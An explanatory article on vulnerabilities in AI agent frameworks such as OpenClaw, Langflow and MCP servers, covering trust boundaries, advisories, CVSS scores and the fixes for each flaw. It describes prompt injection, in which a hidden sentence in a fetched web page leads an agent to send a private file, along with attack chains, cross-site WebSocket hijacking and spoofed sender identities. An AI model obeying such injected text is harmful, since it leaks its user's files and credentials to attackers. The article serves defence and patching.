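# Software vulnerabilities in internet-connected AI agent frameworks and how to patch them

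## What is an agent framework, and what does an internet connection expose?

An AI agent framework is software that connects a large language model to tools, data, memory and outside systems. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. The framework turns some of the returned text into operations on a computer, such as fetching a web page, running a command or writing a file. Some frameworks are programming libraries, while others are finished assistants that people install on a laptop and talk to through WhatsApp or Telegram.

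Most flaws in this software are of types that programmers have known for decades, such as missing logins, unsafe file paths and commands built from untrusted text. An internet connection exposes these flaws to hostile input in several ways. A connected agent may accept connections from other machines. It also reads pages and messages written by strangers, sends its own requests and downloads add-ons. Blocking incoming connections removes only part of this exposure, because the agent will still read a hostile web page if its user sends it there.

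### One request from start to finish

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that appeared in November 2025, is a good worked example. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) maps its components while sorting 470 security advisories about it. Suppose a user sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to summarise a web page and save the summary to a file.

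The message first reaches a channel adapter, the component that connects OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts, works out which conversation the message belongs to and hands it to the gateway. A gateway is the part of a framework that accepts connections, checks who is connecting and passes messages between components. OpenClaw's gateway also holds the logged-in messaging sessions. According to the OpenClaw documentation, it listens by default on port 18789 of 127.0.0.1 (localhost), an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. An operator who wants to use the agent from elsewhere has to change that setting or put a relay in front of the gateway, and then rely on the gateway's token or password to keep strangers out.

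The run itself comes next, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides it into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. The prompt builder assembles the context by joining the user's message to the system instructions, the earlier conversation and the instruction files of any installed skills (a skill or plugin is an add-on containing instructions, code or both). The framework then sends the result to the model provider, which requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. OpenClaw keeps such keys in configuration files. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates these files as a critical exposure if other users of the machine can read them.

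The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request for the framework to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function fetches a page and the argument is the page's address. A parser extracts both, and the tool dispatcher selects the code to run. OpenClaw performs web fetches inside its own process, but it forwards shell commands through the gateway to a separate program on the user's machine, which has the user's own access to files and processes. To fetch the page, the network client sends a request from wherever the framework runs, so it can also reach addresses that outsiders cannot, such as a router's settings page or a company's internal database.

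Once the page arrives, the framework gives the model its text along with the user's request. The model can't reliably tell the two apart. If the page contains a hidden sentence asking for a private file, the model may produce tool calls that send it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. If the page is harmless, the model writes its summary and produces another tool call with a file name and the text to save.

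A permission check should run before that call reaches the disk. For shell commands, OpenClaw compares the command's text with a list of allowed commands and looks up whether the user has approved it. In practice, this check may be inactive. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that in the default setup for a single trusted operator, commands run on the host without an approval prompt, and that the project considers this intended behaviour.

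Finally, the framework saves the exchange to memory and reloads it in later turns, so a sentence injected by a web page can still influence the agent after the user has forgotten the page.

### Libraries, servers, personal agents and tool servers

The same components appear in different products, and who controls their privileges varies by product. LangChain is a library for developers. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who imports such a library also writes the surrounding application and decides what that application may do. A flaw in LangChain reaches the public through thousands of separate programs, and each program's maintainers have to update to the corrected version.

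Langflow is a visual workflow builder that runs as a server. Users connect boxes in a browser to make a workflow, and the server stores and runs it, often with saved keys for databases and model providers. Anyone who can reach the server's port can send it requests, so its security depends heavily on its login checks.

A personal agent such as OpenClaw comes with its planning loop, tools and host access already connected. It runs with the full privileges of whoever starts it, with no intermediate developer to restrict them. The project supports one operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per gateway. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority, so the design cannot safely handle a hostile member of a group chat.

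An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It holds credentials for whatever it provides access to, such as a database password or a code repository token. It usually contains no language model and acts on calls that a model in another program produces.

### How MCP works

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits.

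The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* specification page (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application, which keeps the conversation, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy. It creates one client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with its own server. Servers supply the tools, and the design prevents them from reading the whole conversation or inspecting one another.

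In an ordinary exchange, the client requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument format, and the host adds these to the model's prompt. When the model emits a tool call, the client forwards it, the server runs the tool and the host adds the result to the conversation. Text from the server therefore enters the prompt in both tool descriptions and results. Servers are less separate than they appear, because the output of one can influence the model's next call to another.

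MCP has a local and a network transport. In the local one, the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). This transport opens no network port. But the server's entry in the configuration file names a program for the machine to run, so anyone who can edit the file can choose the program.

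With the network transport, the server runs independently and accepts web requests at a single address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* sets out three protections:

- Servers must check the Origin header, in which a browser names the website that a request came from.
- Servers running locally should listen only on localhost.
- Servers should authenticate all connections.

The header check guards against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a website changes the address behind its own domain name to 127.0.0.1 after a visitor has loaded the page. Because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser lets the page's script exchange data with programs on the visitor's machine. The wording of the list also matters, because internet standards require anything marked "must" but allow exceptions to anything marked "should". A server can therefore follow the specification and still accept calls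 from anyone who can reach it.

A revision of the Model Context Protocol that took effect on 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and sessions. In earlier versions, the server could issue a session identifier after the handshake, and the client would repeat it on every request. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now carries everything the server needs, so the protocol has no sessions to hijack. Servers that must remember something between calls give the model their own identifier, which the model returns as an ordinary argument. The server's author must then ensure that the caller is entitled to whatever the identifier refers to. Clients must also repeat the method and tool name in the request headers, where a filter can inspect them, and servers must refuse a request whose headers and body disagree. Otherwise, a filter could approve one tool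 while the server ran another. Clients can still fall back to the old handshake for older servers, so both designs will remain in use for a while.

### Five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source reaches an operation with more authority. Zhang and colleagues looked for such points in OpenClaw using STRIDE, a standard checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They diagrammed how data moves through the program. Wherever data crossed into a more privileged part, they asked what an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed and which component stood between them.

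They set aside repudiation, which concerns the integrity of logs, and general denial of service, which appears only in a running system. They split tampering in two because the code that builds prompts and the code that runs tools fail in different ways. This left five boundaries, each with a yes-or-no question about the framework's code.

| Boundary | Question | In the request above |
|---|---|---|
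| Text entering the prompt | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | The fetched page joins the user's message |
| Arguments reaching an executor | Is this value safe to hand to the code that will execute it? | A file name from the model ends up in a shell command |
| Actions reaching files and resources | Does this action stay within its sandbox, path and size limits? | The summary goes into the permitted folder |
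| Data leaving by the network | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send out? | The fetch goes to a public site, and no API key appears in the log |
| Callers reaching a handler | May this caller use this function? | The gateway receives a connection and a command |

A flaw's category depends on where the check is missing. For example, if untrusted text from a request header ends up in a log, the flaw counts under data leaving by the network, because the programmer fixes it at the line that writes the log. The scheme is therefore useful for repairing flaws as well as counting them.

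A single attack may cross several boundaries. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page may enter the prompt, become the argument of a command, read a file outside the permitted folder and send it away. The question about prompt text is the hardest of the five to answer because it depends on the meaning of ordinary language. Fixed rules work better for the other four, and a check on any one of them can still stop the attack after the text has got through. OpenClaw similarly advises deciding who can talk to the agent, then limiting where it can act, and assuming that someone can manipulate the model.

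Zhang and colleagues derived these boundaries from one product to form the basis of a code-scanning tool, and they left out failures that depend on the model's judgement. The questions carry over easily to Langflow or an MCP server, though a hosted builder will depend more on how it checks callers and a library more on how it handles arguments.

### How a flaw gets a name, a score and a fix

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately. OpenClaw takes reports by email and asks researchers not to publish anything until a fix exists. The maintainers confirm the flaw, fix it, release a new version and publish an advisory, which describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, gives each advisory an identifier beginning with GHSA. A flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier that lets different databases and scanning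 tools refer to the same vulnerability. Some advisories never receive a CVE, so an operator who searches only for CVEs will miss them.

A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. It combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs a login or some action by a user, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, a flaw normally scores 9.8 if an attacker can use it over the network to gain full control with no login or user action. The score falls to 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary account, and to 8.4 if the attacker needs local access to the machine but no account privileges. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high.

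A score does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Operators check the KEV catalog for that, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, kept by the US agency CISA. CISA adds a flaw when there is a CVE ID for it, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy.

The OpenClaw advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr shows what an advisory usually contains. According to its record in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, the gateway used a list of forbidden settings to limit how the agent could change its own configuration. Version 2026.4.23 replaced this with a short list of permitted settings and rejects everything else. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity because their security model does not treat the language model as trusted, and this check was the explicit barrier between the model and the operator's settings.

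Whether a project treats a report as a vulnerability depends on what it has committed to preventing. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection that don't involve bypassing a policy, login or sandbox. So an attack that tricks the model into misusing a permitted tool could do as much damage as a high-rated flaw and never appear in an advisory.

### Why the same bug does more harm in an agent

Path traversal is the use of a crafted file path to read or write outside the permitted folder. In a photo gallery that runs under its own restricted account, it might let an attacker read other people's pictures, but the same flaw in a personal agent that runs with its owner's permissions can expose login keys, private documents and the configuration file containing the API keys. If the flaw allows writing, the attacker may also be able to install a program that runs whenever the computer starts.

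Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the code's privileges. Every stage of a local agent, from prompt builder to network client, runs with the agent's full privileges, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one stage. Sound components alone do not solve this, because a vetted skill offers little protection if the loader runs its setup code before the permission check, and a sandbox does not help if the dispatcher picks a tool outside it. The gateway is especially sensitive because, as Suwansathit and colleagues note, an attacker who controls it gains access to every component it connects. Stolen credentials then extend the damage to email accounts, cloud services and other machines that had no flaw of their own.

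Operators can reduce this authority by running OpenClaw's tool calls inside a Docker container, which separates them from the rest of the machine. Calls outside the container run directly on the host with full access to files and processes. OpenClaw does not enforce this separation, so how strong it is depends on how the operator has configured Docker.

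## Which flaws are most common?

Most published vulnerabilities in AI software are ordinary programming errors, which an attacker can exploit without going through the language model. A smaller group, called LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, can be exploited only through the model's output or decisions. The distinction matters for repair because the two groups tend to come from different mistakes.

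### How often an attack needs the model

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) searched three public databases for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. The databases were the US National Vulnerability Database, the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV. The searches returned 3,790 records, and merging those that described the same flaw left 2,888.

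Five security researchers then reviewed the records by hand, because the databases don't reliably show whether an attack involves a model. They traced the attacker's input from where it entered the program to the vulnerable operation and decided whether a model was a necessary step. Each researcher labelled the flaws independently before the group discussed disagreements. They left a case out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was insufficient.

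The researchers discarded 2,772 records as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116 flaws, 41 need the model and 75 do not. These 116 flaws make up a dataset called LiLCVE, which the researchers also used to test automated repair tools.

Ma and colleagues treat a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for language models, as an ordinary flaw, even though the attack uses a model file. A crafted file can run an attacker's code through unsafe deserialization (CVE-2024-11394). Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from stored or transmitted data, and it is dangerous when an attacker can write that data. They classify the flaw as ordinary because the attack happens while the program loads the file, before the model has produced anything. They also treat a path traversal flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface, as ordinary because an attacker can reach it through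 normal API requests.

In an older dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities from the LLM supply chain, Ma and colleagues count 11 that need a model, or 0.9%. The 41 flaws here are 1.4% of the 2,888 records and 35% of the 116 flaws that the reviewers kept. Neither of these two shares is a good estimate for agent frameworks. The full collection includes deep learning libraries and basic computing frameworks that never act on a model's output, which lowers the first share. The second depends on how strictly the reviewers decided that an ordinary flaw was "related" to language models.

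### Five kinds of model-dependent flaw

Ma and colleagues divide the 41 flaws according to what the surrounding program does with the model's output.

| What the program does | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code or expressions written by the model | 20 | Langroid, an agent library, evaluated a formula from the model that could contain commands (CVE-2025-46725) |
| Runs database queries written by the model | 7 | A finance add-on for LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, sent the model's query straight to the database (CVE-2024-12909) |
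| Carries out the model's choice of tool or arguments | 7 | In mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server, the attack depends on the model making the harmful tool call (CVE-2025-5273) |
| Displays the model's output | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, showed output in the browser without removing scripts (CVE-2024-3402) |
| Parses the output or passes it to another function | 3 | A tool-call parser in vLLM, a program that serves models, could run code contained in the output (CVE-2025-9141) |

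Generated code and generated queries account for 27 of the 41 cases. In both, the missing check belongs at the trust boundary where arguments reach an executor, so a programmer can add it without changing the model.

To compare the underlying mistakes, Ma and colleagues used the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of programming errors. Four types of injection, in which a program treats untrusted text as code, a command or a query, make up 65.9% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws. The ordinary flaws are more varied. Common types include:

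- path traversal
- cross-site scripting, which makes a web page run an attacker's script in another person's browser
- server-side request forgery (SSRF), which makes a server send a request to an address of the attacker's choice
- resource exhaustion, which uses up a program's memory or processing time.

Non-AI software has much the same mix of flaws, so operators can expect existing security tools and coding rules, when applied, to cover a large part of the problem.

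Injection flaws are so common here partly because of how a case is defined. A case qualifies only if the model's output or decision leads to a dangerous operation, and the most obvious such operation is one that executes text. A path traversal flaw in an upload form can't qualify, even if the form is closely connected to an agent. The figures are therefore a guide to where to look first in code that uses a model's output, but they don't show that adding a model makes programmers more likely to write injection flaws.

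### Are model-dependent flaws more severe?

Ma and colleagues report that 21 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws (51.2%) are critical. They conclude that these flaws are more severe than both ordinary flaws in AI software and flaws in conventional software. The latest version of the study, from July 2026, gives two different sets of figures for these gaps in severity.

| Comparison group | Gap in the abstract | Gap in the body | Critical share implied by the abstract | Critical share implied by the body |
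|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in AI software | 15.5 | 28.8 | 35.7% | 22.4% |
| Conventional software | 30.3 | 35.1 | 20.9% | 16.1% |

The implied shares come from subtracting each gap from 51.2%, assuming the gaps are in percentage points. The body describes its gaps as averages across several datasets, which may explain part of the difference. The same kind of AI software flaw has the higher share in both versions, but the gap between the two kinds is nearly twice as large in one version as in the other.

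The sample is also so small that reclassifying one flaw would change the critical share by 2.4 points. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 36% to 66%. The lower end is close to the 35.7% that the abstract implies for ordinary flaws, so chance could explain much of the smaller gap but is less likely to explain the larger one.

The flaws were not a random sample, however, because they came from Huntr's list, which favours components with paid bounties. Researchers who hope to be paid also have a reason to demonstrate the worst possible outcome. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the list may leave out components found elsewhere, but defend it as diverse and practically relevant to security. The selection matters less when comparing the 41 flaws with the 75 ordinary ones, since both groups come from the same list. Comparisons with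 conventional software are weaker because other researchers assembled those datasets for other purposes.

The type of flaw also matters, because flaws that let an attacker run code usually get a high CVSS score whether or not a model is involved, and nearly half of the LLM-in-the-loop cases involve generated code or expressions. Comparing them with ordinary code injection flaws would be a fairer test. The results also depend heavily on how the flaws are grouped. In an earlier draft of the study, the LLM-in-the-loop label covered a broader set of about a hundred flaws, including many deserialization and path traversal cases, and only 23.4% were critical.

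Finally, CVSS severity scores are of little use for estimating how often an attack would work, because they don't measure how often a particular model follows an injected instruction. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed malicious outputs and did not establish whether a live model would produce them. The evidence therefore supports treating these flaws as urgent when they let model output execute code, but it doesn't establish that the model's involvement makes a flaw more severe.

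### Where OpenClaw's advisories fall

LiLCVE covers vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, before the rush of reports about personal agents. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 OpenClaw advisories dated from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of the system an attacker can interact with, and compared the full set with a snapshot of 190 advisories from February.

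| Attack surface | February | April | Change in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | +4.6 |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | +6.9 |
| Command approval filter | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | −7.8 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | −6.4 |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | −0.6 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | +2.3 |
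| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | −0.3 |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) | +1.3 |

By April, the gateway and the messaging channels accounted for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also had the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The command filter fell from first place in February to third, although its count rose from 46 to 77. Its share shrank because advisories elsewhere increased faster, so the decline doesn't indicate whether the filter improved.

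These figures fit the broader finding that most flaws are ordinary, since many of the gateway and channel problems concern logins and permissions. But Suwansathit and colleagues did not sort the advisories by whether an attack needs the model. The command filter and tool dispatch together have 146 advisories, and both handle operations that the model initiates. Some of those flaws probably meet Ma and colleagues' definition, so the 1.4% share from their collection may be far too low for a personal agent.

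Parts of the OpenClaw study still use the February counts. Its detailed discussions cover 35 advisories for messaging channels, 7 for plugins and 40 for the gateway. By April, the totals had reached 119, 28 and 121. The table shows the distribution of all 470 advisories, but the breakdown of causes within the channels covers fewer than a third of the channel advisories.

### What an advisory count measures

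An advisory exists because someone looked for a flaw, reported it and persuaded the maintainers to publish it, so the number of advisories depends on how much attention a project receives as well as on the quality of its code. OpenClaw received an unusual amount of attention. Suwansathit and colleagues note that it gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. It became a prominent target for researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports.

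A surge of interest among researchers probably explains the timing of the OpenClaw reports. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories in the 17 days to 16 February, or about four a day. Another 150 followed in the next 12 days, or more than twelve a day. The pace then dropped to about five a day, adding 247 by mid-April. OpenClaw's code was changing during this period, but it is unlikely to have become three times less secure in late February and then recovered.

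The total also depends on how flaws are counted. In the February data, 13 advisories concern the same mistake in different messaging adapters, which identified senders by names that the senders could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all of them. If the adapters had shared one faulty check, the mistake might have produced a single advisory with the same effect on users.

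Only 11 OpenClaw advisories concern the text that the model reads, but this doesn't show that attacks through that text are rare, because the project doesn't count prompt injection on its own as a vulnerability.

A project may have no security advisories because nobody has reviewed it. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 8,060 usable MCP servers from six online marketplaces and found that 21.9% had not been updated for more than a year. If someone discovers a flaw in an abandoned server, there may be nobody to confirm it or publish a fix. An operator choosing between two frameworks would learn more from how quickly each project fixes reported flaws, and whether the same mistake recurs, than from the number of advisories.

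### Why a risky function is not yet a vulnerability

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by scanning the code. Guo and colleagues searched their 8,060 servers for functions that make network requests, run code or system commands, handle files or alter web pages, and flagged 4,095 (51%). More than 2,700 contained network requests, 1,482 contained functions that can run code and about 1,410 contained system commands.

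Servers need many of these functions to do their jobs. A server that fetches web pages has to make network requests, and one that edits documents has to open files. The search list includes Python's standard function for opening a file, which appears in many harmless programs. Guo and colleagues accept that a match does not necessarily imply active exploitation, and they treat the matches as places that deserve an audit.

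A risky function becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can influence what it does, no adequate check stops them, and the result gives them power they did not already have. For example, a scanner will flag an MCP server that runs a fixed command to list recent changes to a code project, even though a caller can't change the command. The server does have a flaw if it builds the command from a project name in a tool call and a crafted name can add a second command. Because both versions may call the same function, a reviewer has to follow the data from its source to the function to tell them apart, as Ma and colleagues' reviewers did for each suspected LLM-in-the-loop flaw.

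The headline figure also depends on what a study counts. Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that 11.2% of MCP servers contain code that potentially invokes sensitive functions, but the scan they describe later flagged 51%. Neither figure is the share of servers that an attacker could exploit.

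## How do outsiders gain control through unprotected interfaces?

The simplest attack on an agent framework is an ordinary request to its interface. If the server runs code, saves files or starts the agent for anyone who asks, the attacker doesn't need to plant instructions in a web page or mislead a model. The missing check is usually the last of the five trust boundaries, which is whether the caller is allowed to use the function.

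Langflow, the visual workflow builder, has a browser interface that communicates with the server through endpoints, which are addresses that each accept one kind of request. Three of these endpoints had serious flaws, and requiring a login was the right fix for only one of them.

### Langflow's code checker

Langflow users can write their own components in Python, and one endpoint checks that code. Before version 1.3.0, this endpoint accepted code without a login. It passed the code to `exec()`, a Python function that runs text as a program, so a stranger could run commands on the server by submitting them for checking (CVE-2025-3248). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. GitLab's advisory database gives the same score and the same fixed version.

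The developers repaired the endpoint by requiring a logged-in user. However, Langflow has an automatic login setting that gives an administrator's access token to any visitor who requests one, and a stranger can use that token to pass the login check. GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory on a later Langflow flaw, describes this setting as the default.

### Langflow's public flows

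Langflow calls its workflows "flows". A user can make a flow public so that visitors can use a chatbot, for example, without creating an account. The endpoint that prepares a public flow therefore has to accept anonymous requests.

The mistake was an optional field in those requests that let visitors supply their own version of a flow. If they did, the server built that version instead of loading the saved one from its database (CVE-2026-33017). Flows can contain Python code, which Langflow passed to `exec()` with no sandbox. The code ran while the server was still assembling the flow, so a check when the flow started would have come too late.

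According to the advisory that GCVE reproduces, an attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which anyone with a shared link could find. If automatic login was on, the attacker did not need an existing public flow, because the administrator token allowed them to create one. The attacker's code then had all the privileges of the server process, so it could read API keys, database passwords, cloud tokens, and the flows and messages stored in Langflow.

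The advisory recommends removing the optional field so that anonymous visitors can run only what the owner has saved. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of a public flow. According to the security company SonicWall, the released patch makes the server run only the stored flow and shows a confirmation prompt when the data changes. Turning off automatic login would not have been enough to protect a server that already had a public flow.

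Sources differed on which version was safe. Langflow's release notes for version 1.8.2 listed a fix, and several databases repeated this. *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) reports that a public exploit still worked on both the Python package and the Docker image of 1.8.2. The maintainers then confirmed that 1.9.0, which had not yet been released, was the first fixed version. CISA had already added the flaw to its KEV catalog. Engelberg and Ouzan found that the exploit failed against a nightly development build and recommended using that build in the meantime. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability record, now also gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. It lists some early development builds of 1.9.0 as vulnerable, so operators who installed one of those need to update too.

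Summaries also give different severity scores, depending on which version of CVSS they use. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) lists both correct scores, 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under the newer CVSS 4.0.

### Langflow's file upload

When a browser uploads a file, it sends the contents and a file name, which the sender can set to anything. Langflow used this name without removing sequences that mean "go up one folder". An attacker could therefore use a crafted name to place a file anywhere the server process could write (CVE-2026-5027). Tenable (2026), the security company that found the flaw, advises upgrading to 1.9.0 or later. The Hacker News (2026) called the flaw unpatched in a June headline, which conflicts with Tenable's advisory.

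Tenable's *CVE-2026-33309* appears to describe the same weakness under a second number. In an earlier fix, Langflow's developers had added a check on file names in a request's URL, but an upload carries its file name in the form data, which the fix didn't cover. The component that writes files to disk had no check either. Checking there that the final path lies inside the storage folder would protect every route to the disk, including any that developers add later.

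Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) gives the official severity score as 8.8, which assumes that the attacker has an ordinary account. But Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck, quoted by The Hacker News, says that automatic login removes this requirement in a default installation and that the flaw allows remote code execution. Without the login requirement, the score would be 9.8. An operator who prioritizes patches by the official score would therefore underestimate the risk to a server with default settings.

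| Flaw | What the server trusted | Effect of the repair | CVSS 3.1 score | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code from any caller | Callers must log in | 9.8 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A visitor's replacement for the saved flow | Visitors can run only the saved flow | 9.8 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | The name that came with an uploaded file | The name can no longer choose the folder | 8.8 | 1.9.0 |

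Updating Langflow to version 1.9.0 is no longer enough. The security company Field Effect reports another flaw with a score of 9.8, CVE-2026-9198, which affects versions up to 1.10.0. IBM lists a further flaw in versions up to 1.11.2 in a security bulletin and recommends updating to 1.11.3.

### Who can reach the server

Automatic login may be reasonable when one person uses Langflow on a laptop, but it is dangerous on a shared server, where other people can also send requests.

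A computer usually has several network interfaces. One is the loopback interface at 127.0.0.1, and others connect to Wi-Fi, an office network or the internet. When a server starts, it binds to an address, which determines where it listens. Other machines cannot connect directly to a server bound to 127.0.0.1, but a server bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on every interface.

People often choose 0.0.0.0 because they want to open the interface from a phone or another computer. With containers, an operator can also expose a server to the network without changing any setting in the framework itself. A program inside a container has to listen beyond the container's loopback interface before the host can reach it, and Docker normally publishes a container's port on all of the host's interfaces. Langflow often runs in cloud and container environments, as Engelberg and Ouzan note, so this risk is common.

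| Deployment | Who can send requests | Protection it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Listening on 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same machine, including its web browser | A login and a check on which website sent the request |
| Listening on all interfaces | Anyone on the local network, and possibly the internet | A login for every sensitive function, and a firewall |
| Behind a proxy on the same machine | Anyone who can reach the proxy | A login that doesn't depend on the caller's apparent address |
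| On a hosting platform with a public address | Anyone | A login, or only functions that are safe for strangers to use |

A reverse proxy receives requests from outside and passes them to the server. If it runs on the same machine as the server, every request it forwards arrives from 127.0.0.1, so software that lets local connections skip the login will also let in anyone on the internet who can reach the proxy.

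Proxies record the original caller's address in a header called X-Forwarded-For, but a caller can write that header too. IBM's bulletin describes a Langflow function that was supposed to install MCP settings only for callers on the same machine. A logged-in remote user could pass as local by forging the header (CVE-2026-9186). A safer server checks the address of the actual connection and uses the header only if the request comes from a proxy the operator has named.

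IBM scores this flaw at 6.5, counting only the unauthorised change to a file. That understates the risk, because code editors read the file to find and start their MCP servers. An attacker who can add an entry may get code running on the editor's machine the next time it loads the file.

### Requests from a hostile web page

A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, but that includes the user's browser. A page from any website can instruct the browser to send the server a request. The browser normally prevents the page from reading the reply, but the server may already have acted on the request. If the user has logged in to the server, the browser may also attach the login cookie.

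OpenClaw's gateway uses WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Browsers usually restrict a page from reading replies from other sites, but they don't apply this restriction to WebSockets. The server therefore has to check the Origin header itself and refuse sites it doesn't recognise. Without this check, a hostile page may be able to operate the agent through the victim's browser.

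Langflow and OpenClaw have both had flaws of this type. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* describes CVE-2025-34291 as an origin validation error, meaning that the server doesn't properly check where a request came from. The flaw affects version 1.6.9 and earlier, scores 9.4 under CVSS 4.0 and could let an attacker without an account run code. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253 as cross-site WebSocket hijacking, scored 8.8. CVSS 3.1 lowers the score of an attack that needs the victim to open a page by the same amount as one that needs an ordinary account. The first condition is much easier to meet for a personal agent whose owner browses the web all day.

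### People who can message the agent

A personal agent can receive commands from outside without listening on any public address, because its messages arrive through services such as Telegram. The list of permitted senders then serves as its login. Anyone who passes as a permitted sender can ask the agent to read a file or run a command.

OpenClaw's adapters for several platforms made the mistake of identifying people by names that those people could change. Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after two of the repairs. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent identifier and a display name that its owner can edit. OpenClaw accepted a match on either one. If an operator had permitted "alice", any other user of the same chat service could change their display name to "alice" and start giving the agent instructions.

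The fix removed display names from the comparison. The developers also removed "name" from the kinds of match the function could report, so the compiler, which checks the program before it runs, will flag any code that still relies on a match by name.

Telegram has a slower version of the same problem. Each account has a permanent number and an optional username. If the owner gives up the username, somebody else can claim it, so a stranger may later get in through an entry meant for a trusted colleague. OpenClaw had an automated test confirming that people on the list could get in by username. As part of the fix, the developers reversed the test, so it now passes only if the adapter blocks people who try to get in that way.

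On its own, this change would have locked out every user listed by username. OpenClaw's developers therefore extended its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each listed username with Telegram and replace it with the account's permanent number. The lookup returns whichever account holds the username when the command runs. If a username changed hands before the migration, the new list will permanently admit the wrong person, so operators should confirm the numbers with the people they meant to list.

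### Forged messages from a chat platform

Checking the sender's identifier is useful only if the message came from the platform. Some platforms deliver messages by webhook, a request sent to a web address on the operator's server. Anyone who discovers the address can send a request there and claim to be any sender. To prevent this, the platform computes a signature from the message and a secret it shares with the operator. The adapter repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.

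Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined 35 channel advisories and found that 10 concerned this check. Often, the adapter skipped the check for requests that came from the same machine or through a proxy, which could be every request in a real deployment. The adapter for Twilio, a phone and text messaging service, offered this exception as an option labeled "less secure" in its documentation. The fixes removed such exceptions and made the adapters verify the signature every time.

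These fixes mostly deleted code. The platforms already supplied permanent identifiers and signatures, and their documentation explained which fields users could change. Because each developer worked separately on one platform, Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a common interface for identity and signatures, with a shared set of tests for every new adapter.

### Testing MCP servers on the public internet

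Advisories show how a flaw works but not how many running servers are exposed. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers and tested them directly.

Padilla collected addresses of possible MCP servers from eleven sources, including code repositories, MCP directories, public logs of website certificates and internet scanning services. The last of four runs began with 4,110 addresses. A program sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and counted it as a server if the reply had the right form. These checks confirmed 640 different servers between 15 and 24 July 2026.

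A second program then tested 414 of them. Some of its 34 modules examined the tool descriptions, while others sent requests with controlled values and watched for signs of a flaw. Padilla reviewed the stronger results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers. Nineteen of these were public when the study appeared.

In one public case, lectorium-corpus-mcp, a tool that searches a collection of documents, inserted the user's search text directly into a database query. Padilla sent text that would make the query match every record. The reply was much larger than normal, which showed that the database had treated the text as part of the command. The maintainer has released a patch.

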